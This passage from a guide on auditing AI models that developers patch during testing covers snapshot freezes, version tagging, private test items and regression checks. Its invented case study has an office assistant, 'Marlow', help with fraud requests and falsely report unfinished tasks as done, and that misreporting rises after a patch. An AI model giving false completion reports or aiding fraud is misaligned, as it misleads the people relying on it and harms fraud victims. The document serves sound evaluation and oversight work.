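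The auditor should negotiate the right to describe publicly any serious fault it finds, which version had it, and whether a later version still does. The developer could ask for a short delay while it makes repairs, and ask the auditor to remove details that would help an attacker. These suggestions are an inference from the 2025 terms. Without that right, the terms make it easier to publish a fault that the developer left alone than one it repaired.

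### During testing

The auditor then follows five steps:

1. Keep the frozen snapshot available beside any patched version. The auditor can then run the same test on both, which makes it easier to tell a change in the model from a change in the test. This step is mostly an inference, though it relies on the continued access that Charnock and colleagues recommend.
2. Log every change with the time, the reason, the layers affected and the person who approved it. The Australian rules cover most of this.
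3. Tag every result with the model version, the test version and the purpose of the run. The network recommends all three.
4. Report each version's results separately. No guidance in the comparison above forbids pooling, so this step is an inference.
5. Keep some tests away from the developer. The network recommends keeping questions or answers private, and extending this to a developer's patches is an inference.

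The network's advice on splitting tests is mainly for evaluators who tune their own prompts to improve a model's performance. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of items for tuning and keeping the rest for the final result. An auditor who also expects patches needs to keep the final items hidden from the developer, and will probably want to reserve a larger share of items for this purpose. With 100 private items, a fault that affects 5% of requests would appear about five times, too few to measure a repair well.

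### After a patch

The auditor should first test the reported fault with items the developer has not seen, then run regression tests in other areas. The network similarly advises evaluators who find mistakes in their own software to record the problem, decide whether to rerun the affected tests, and note any remedy. With a retrained model, however, nobody can say in advance which tests the change affected.

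The rules in this table are inferences from the fine-tuning experiments and from how laboratories treat changes to certified products.

| Change | Minimum repeat | When to repeat more |
|---|---|---|
| A layer the tests did not use | A short check of earlier results | The check gives different results |
| A filter | All safeguard tests, including some harmless requests | The filter interacts with tools |
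| The system prompt | Safeguard tests and tests of tendencies | The prompt also changes what tools the model can use |
| Further training on one fault | New tests of that fault and a sample from every other area | Another area gets worse, or an old result was close to a danger threshold |
| New tools or extensive retraining | The whole audit | – |

The sample from each area has to be large enough to detect a change that would matter. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, a set of eight general questions did not reveal large changes. An auditor who checks many areas will also find some apparent declines by chance, and should confirm a decline with new items before reporting it as an effect of the patch.

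### A four-week audit

Marlow is an invented assistant that handles email and invoices for office workers. Its developer plans to launch it on day 30 and gives an auditor 28 calendar days, equivalent to the 20 business days in the EU's code. They agree to freeze the model from days 1 to 9 and from days 22 to 28. Only a fault that is already harming someone counts as an emergency.

The auditor prepares three kinds of test:

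- 600 requests for help with fraud, of which it will keep 300 private;
- 200 office tasks that Marlow can't fully complete, to see whether it falsely reports that it has finished;
- 100 hacking tasks, which the auditor runs without safeguards or a system prompt.

The hacking tasks and fraud requests run automatically, but the auditor's staff can run and read only about 60 office tasks a day.

During the first freeze, version A helps with 36 of the 300 fraud requests that the auditor is willing to share and 33 of the 300 private ones. It makes false reports in 8 of the 200 office tasks. It completes 14 of the hacking tasks, well below the 50 that the developer treats as dangerous. On day 9, the auditor gives the developer the 36 shareable fraud requests that version A helped with.

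On day 10, the developer trains Marlow to refuse such requests, creating version B. Because the weights have changed, the auditor decides to repeat part of the audit in all three areas. Version B refuses every fraud request the developer has seen but helps with 18 of the private ones, so the patch has removed a little under half of the failures. Hacking barely changes, but false reports rise from 8 to 21. If the two versions were equally honest, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test.

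One bad result among several comparisons could be luck, so the auditor repeats the honesty tests in full. It runs 200 new office tasks on both versions, which takes until day 21. Version A makes 7 false reports and version B makes 19. The increase has now appeared on two separate sets of tasks, so the auditor reports it to the developer. The auditor could make this comparison only because version A was still available.

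The developer has no repair ready, so version B becomes the release candidate and the final freeze begins. A tester who has not seen the earlier findings writes 300 more fraud requests, and version B helps with 20 of them.

On the evening of day 26, the developer creates version C by adding a line to the system prompt that tells Marlow to list any unfinished steps. Nobody outside the company uses Marlow yet, so the change isn't an emergency, and the auditor asks for four more days to run another 200 office tasks. The developer refuses to delay the launch. The auditor decides to spend day 27 testing version C rather than version B, which will never reach the public, and day 28 finishing the report.

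| Test | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud requests shared with the developer | 36 of 300 | 0 of 300 | – |
| Private fraud requests | 33 of 300 | 18 of 300 | – |
| Fraud requests from the second tester | – | 20 of 300 | 19 of 300 |
| False reports, first set of office tasks | 8 of 200 | 21 of 200 | – |
| False reports, new office tasks | 7 of 200 | 19 of 200 | 2 of 60 |
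| Hacking tasks completed | 14 of 100 | 15 of 100 | – |

Two false reports in 60 tasks looks like a large improvement on 19 in 200. But the 95% confidence interval for version C runs from 0.4% to 11.5%, which includes version B's rate of 9.5%. The hacking result carries over more easily, because the developer's record shows the same weights in both versions and those tests don't use the system prompt. The final scope statement reads:

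> The auditor tested three versions of Marlow over 28 days. On day 26, the developer broke the agreed freeze by adding one line to version B's system prompt. This created version C, which the developer intends to release and which the auditor had one day to test. Version C helped with 19 of 300 new fraud requests (6.3%). It falsely reported finishing 2 of 60 office tasks (3.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 11.5%). Version B did so on 19 of 200, but these results do not establish that version C is more honest. The auditor did not repeat the hacking tests on version C. It instead applies version B's result of 15 in 100, from tests without safeguards or a system prompt, because the developer's record shows that the two versions have identical weights. The auditor did not check this independently. It tested Marlow only in English and through the API, so these conclusions do not cover other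 products, or any later change to the weights or configuration.

A shorter statement that "independent experts tested Marlow for four weeks and found a false-report rate of 3.3%" would be misleading, because 27 of the 28 days were spent on other work. The Canadian government department ISED says in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that disclosure should let readers judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, let other evaluators repeat it. The developer should include the full scope statement in its model report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for such reports, starting with chemical and biological tests.

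### Short access, computing costs and launch dates

Few auditors get four weeks of access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access it had given an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests.

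An auditor with only four days can still label the version, save the configuration, tag results and list what it did not test, because these steps take little time. It should ask the developer not to change the audited copy until the audit ends, and it should report any faults then. If the developer insists on patching a fault on day 3, the auditor could spend an hour or two on new tests of the patched fault and list everything else as untested on the patched version.

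Giving evaluators more access to a model can partly make up for having less time. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, and that detailed information about the model helps the evaluator interpret results faster. They also suggest that prompt-and-reply access might be enough for a minor update. That could make it easier to repeat part of the audit, but a developer should not call an update minor just because the training run was short.

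Running the same tests on two versions can double their computing cost. If each of Marlow's office tasks uses a million tokens at $5 per million, running 200 of them on the old version would cost $1,000. Reading the results would take the auditor's staff more than three days. For tests like these, staff time is often a tighter limit than computing cost. The developer can reduce its own costs by storing the old snapshot and running it only when the auditor needs it.

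An auditor that can't run every test has to choose which to run. AISI's account of the international network's discussions leaves open which measures evaluators should prioritise. For a patched model, the auditor should usually start with new tests of the reported fault, because the developer will probably claim to have fixed it. It should then sample the areas where a decline would cause the most harm. It can leave out capability tests if only a filter changed and the original tests ran without filters.

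Developers also have a legitimate objection to long freezes. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up staff time and may delay releases. A delay can hurt developers even when the patch proves harmless, and it may put users at risk by keeping an unsafe older model in use for longer. Agreeing on standard terms in advance and appointing one person to handle the auditor's requests would reduce the work without shortening the tests.

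In a voluntary audit, the auditor can't force the developer to postpone a launch, but they can agree beforehand that if the model changes late, the developer will choose between allowing more testing time and accepting a narrower public conclusion. The auditor can also test the public model in the week after launch. This is too late to protect the first users, but it checks the model people are using, and under the terms OpenAI described in 2025, the auditor could publish the results without asking permission.
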